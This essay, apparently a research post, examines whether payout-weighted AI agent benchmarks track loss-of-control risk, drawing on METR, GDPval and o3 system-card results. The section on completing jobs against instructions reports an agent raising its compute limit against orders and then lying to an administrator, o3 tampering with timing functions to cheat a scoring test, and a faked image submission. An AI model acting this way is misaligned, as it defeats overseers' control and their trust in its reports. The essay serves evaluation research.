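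A dollar-weighted benchmark would probably have missed most of this. METR reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help. If a benchmark required an agent to do the whole job alone, the agent would therefore fail many of these tasks, even though the people working with it had become much faster. The Remote Labor Index has this limitation because it counts a project only if the agent completes it. Even full automation of AI research would barely move a wage-weighted score, as the earlier calculation showed.

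Outside benchmarks can also test only the models that developers make available. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that results from the public models alone fit a single jump in ability followed by progress at the old pace. The continuing acceleration became clear only when METR included Anthropic's internal models.

The Remote Labor Index rose quickly over the same period, from 2.5% to 15.8% in nine months. But its first results date from October 2025, when METR's faster period begins, so there is no earlier trend to show whether progress accelerated. Running older models under the new conditions could partly fix this.

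METR's approach also has a serious drawback, since outsiders can't check it properly. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the published assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. It told METR it wanted to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. The missing evidence includes intermediate measures of progress, estimates of algorithmic improvement, and details of possible bottlenecks. Bot Mutiny also reports that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing between capabilities and safety.

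METR disclosed that one member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work. It also acknowledged that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies. Readers have to decide how far to trust METR's judgement.

The public figures are also limited because they mostly cover well-specified tasks and rely on benchmarks that are becoming too easy for the best models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

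In early November, Anthropic warned in its filing to sell shares to the public that it might soon meet its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. Cotra read METR's assessment as showing that Anthropic already had. On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amended filing that it had met the threshold, but based this on what it expected from future models. Faster research isn't the same as losing control of AI, but it leaves people less time to find out whether the next model is safe.

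### Failures that cost more than the job

Payouts measure what clients pay for success, so a dollar-weighted score doesn't reflect how much harm a failure causes. Suppose two agents each complete jobs worth 60% of the money in a benchmark. On the remaining jobs, one returns an empty folder and the other deletes the client's files. They get the same score, although clients would prefer to hire the first.

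For GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues asked professionals to rate how serious GPT-5's failures were. The raters called about 3% of them catastrophic, which included mistakes such as giving a wrong diagnosis or recommending fraud. "Catastrophic" here means very bad for a customer or employer, and none of these failures was close to a loss of control over AI.

Even so, 3% is enough to change the economics. GPT-5 lost 61% of its comparisons with professionals, so if the rated failures were typical, about 1.8% of all tasks ended in a catastrophic failure. The earlier calculation put the saving from trying GPT-5 first at $54 per task. That saving disappears if uncaught failures do enough damage:

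```
share of tasks with a catastrophic failure  =  61% × 3%       ≈  1.8%
damage that cancels the saving:
    if nobody catches these failures        =  $54 / 1.8%     ≈  $3,000
    if checkers catch nine out of ten       =  $54 / 0.18%    ≈  $30,000
```

A wrong diagnosis can easily cost more than $30,000. The price of a task is also a poor guide to the damage it can do. A client might pay $50 for a small change to a checkout page, but a mistake there could expose thousands of customers' card details.

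Designers could subtract the estimated damage an agent causes from its earnings, and this might work well for ordinary business mistakes. It wouldn't work for loss of control, because there is no agreed price for a harm that nobody could reverse or compensate for. Reporting the rate of seriously harmful failures separately would be simpler and would let readers decide how much they care about it.

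### Completing the job against instructions

An agent can also complete a job in a worrying way. The o3 system card describes a test by Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems. Apollo gave an agent 100 computing credits, too few for an urgent training job, and told it not to change the limit. The agent raised the limit to 500. When a system administrator asked about the unusual usage, the agent falsely replied that it had stayed within the original limit.

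A client who saw only the finished training job might have paid in full. A payout-weighted score would then count the job as a success, even though the agent ignored a restriction and lied to the person responsible for enforcing it. Apollo thought o3 and o4-mini were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm this way, but warned that they could cause smaller harms if nobody monitored them.

Agents can also cheat on the test itself. When METR asked o3 to make a piece of code run faster, it successfully tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 attempts. In some cases, it changed the timing functions to report an impossibly short time. METR scores successful cheating as zero. If it had counted these attempts as successes, o3 would have looked better at AI research because it cheated.

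SWE-Lancer prevents some cheating by hiding its tests until the agent has finished. That makes the earnings more trustworthy, but it also makes the benchmark a poor test of whether the agent would cheat if it could. Human judges on the Remote Labor Index can notice deception, as they did when GPT-5.5 submitted a fake picture of a bathroom. But the automation rate counts that project as a failure, the same as a corrupted file.

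Payouts can reward the wrong behaviour. If a benchmark has no client to answer questions, an agent that stops to ask whether it may delete a database earns nothing, while one that deletes it without asking and finishes the job earns the full payout. Training agents only to maximize earnings on such a benchmark would teach them not to ask.

Loss of control depends on what an agent can do, what it tends to do and how well people can stop it. Dollar-weighted scores mostly measure what it can do. An agent's earnings could therefore rise while the risk fell, if its developer had made it more obedient or improved the monitoring. The risk could also rise while the agent's abilities stayed the same, if a company gave it much more access to its systems.

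### General ability as a common cause

Defenders of dollar-weighted scores can reasonably reply that dangerous abilities, even if nobody pays for them, may improve together with the abilities that clients do pay for. An agent that can plan, use tools and correct its own mistakes will be better at both paid work and hacking. A score that measured general ability well would then give some warning of danger, just as a school exam can predict success in a job that involves none of its questions.

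Suppose a dollar-weighted score and a score for dangerous abilities are correlated only because both depend on general ability. The correlation between them should then equal the product of their correlations with general ability. If each has a correlation of 0.9 with general ability, their correlation with each other should be 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. The dollar-weighted score would then be a useful predictor of dangerous abilities even though it doesn't test any.

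Researchers could test this by running many models on the same paid work and the same risk tests. They should use detailed results, such as the percentage of hacking challenges solved, rather than ratings like High, which have too few levels. They should also use versions of the models that don't refuse dangerous requests, because refusals would make a capable model with good safeguards look incapable.

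A high correlation wouldn't be enough to confirm the reply. Models have improved at nearly everything over time, so almost any two measures of them will be correlated. The more informative figure is the correlation that remains after accounting for general ability, which researchers could measure with an index like Epoch AI's, leaving out any tests that also appear in the two scores. Write d for the dollar score, r for the risk score and g for general ability:

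```
remaining correlation  =  (corr(d,r) − corr(d,g) × corr(r,g))
                          / √((1 − corr(d,g)²) × (1 − corr(r,g)²))
```

If the dollar and risk scores had a correlation of 0.85, and each had a correlation of 0.9 with general ability, the correlation between them after controlling for general ability would be only about 0.21. A remaining correlation near zero would support the idea that general ability explains the link between them. But it would also mean that the dollar score added nothing to a general index as a predictor of risk, and a general index is usually much cheaper than having people judge 240 freelance projects. To be worth using as risk evidence, a dollar-weighted score would have to predict danger better than the index alone.

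There are far too few models to settle this now. The first published comparison of Remote Labor Index earnings covered six models, and with that many, a correlation of 0.8 would have a 95% interval from about −0.03 to 0.98. With 30 models, the interval would narrow to 0.62–0.90. Distinguishing a remaining correlation of 0.21 from zero would take about 90 models, and more if many came from the same developer and resembled each other.

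Comparing models released at the same time avoids the problem that everything improves together. o3 and o4-mini came out on the same day, and the system card has results for both on several tests related to risk:

| Test | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Professional-level hacking challenges, within 12 attempts | 59% | 41% |
| Finding and exploiting security flaws, tested by the security company Pattern Labs | 29% | 34% |
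| Reproducing OpenAI employees' code changes | 44% | 39% |
| Replicating AI research papers | 18% | 24% |
| Sabotaging another AI model when told to, average score | 0.58 | 0.17 |

o3 leads on three tests and o4-mini on two. They even trade places within the same danger, since o3 does better on one set of hacking tests and o4-mini on the other. Some of the smaller gaps may be chance, and Apollo ran some of the sabotage tests only once. Still, nobody could use a single measure of ability to predict all five rankings. Astra's near-perfect results on reverse engineering and poor results on DNA design, described earlier, show an even larger gap within one model.

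General ability probably explains more of the difference between models when their scores are far apart. A model that completes 60% of the Remote Labor Index will almost certainly be better at hacking than one that completes 2%, so a large jump in the automation rate is a good reason to run risk tests sooner. The rate is much weaker evidence about which of two similar models is more dangerous, or whether either has crossed a particular risk threshold.

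METR's assessment also suggests that measures of general ability miss much of the information relevant to this risk. Its public estimate relies on a general index, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, such as intermediate measures of progress and details of bottlenecks. The evaluators with the best access to data on this risk therefore relied heavily on evidence about how AI research works inside the company.
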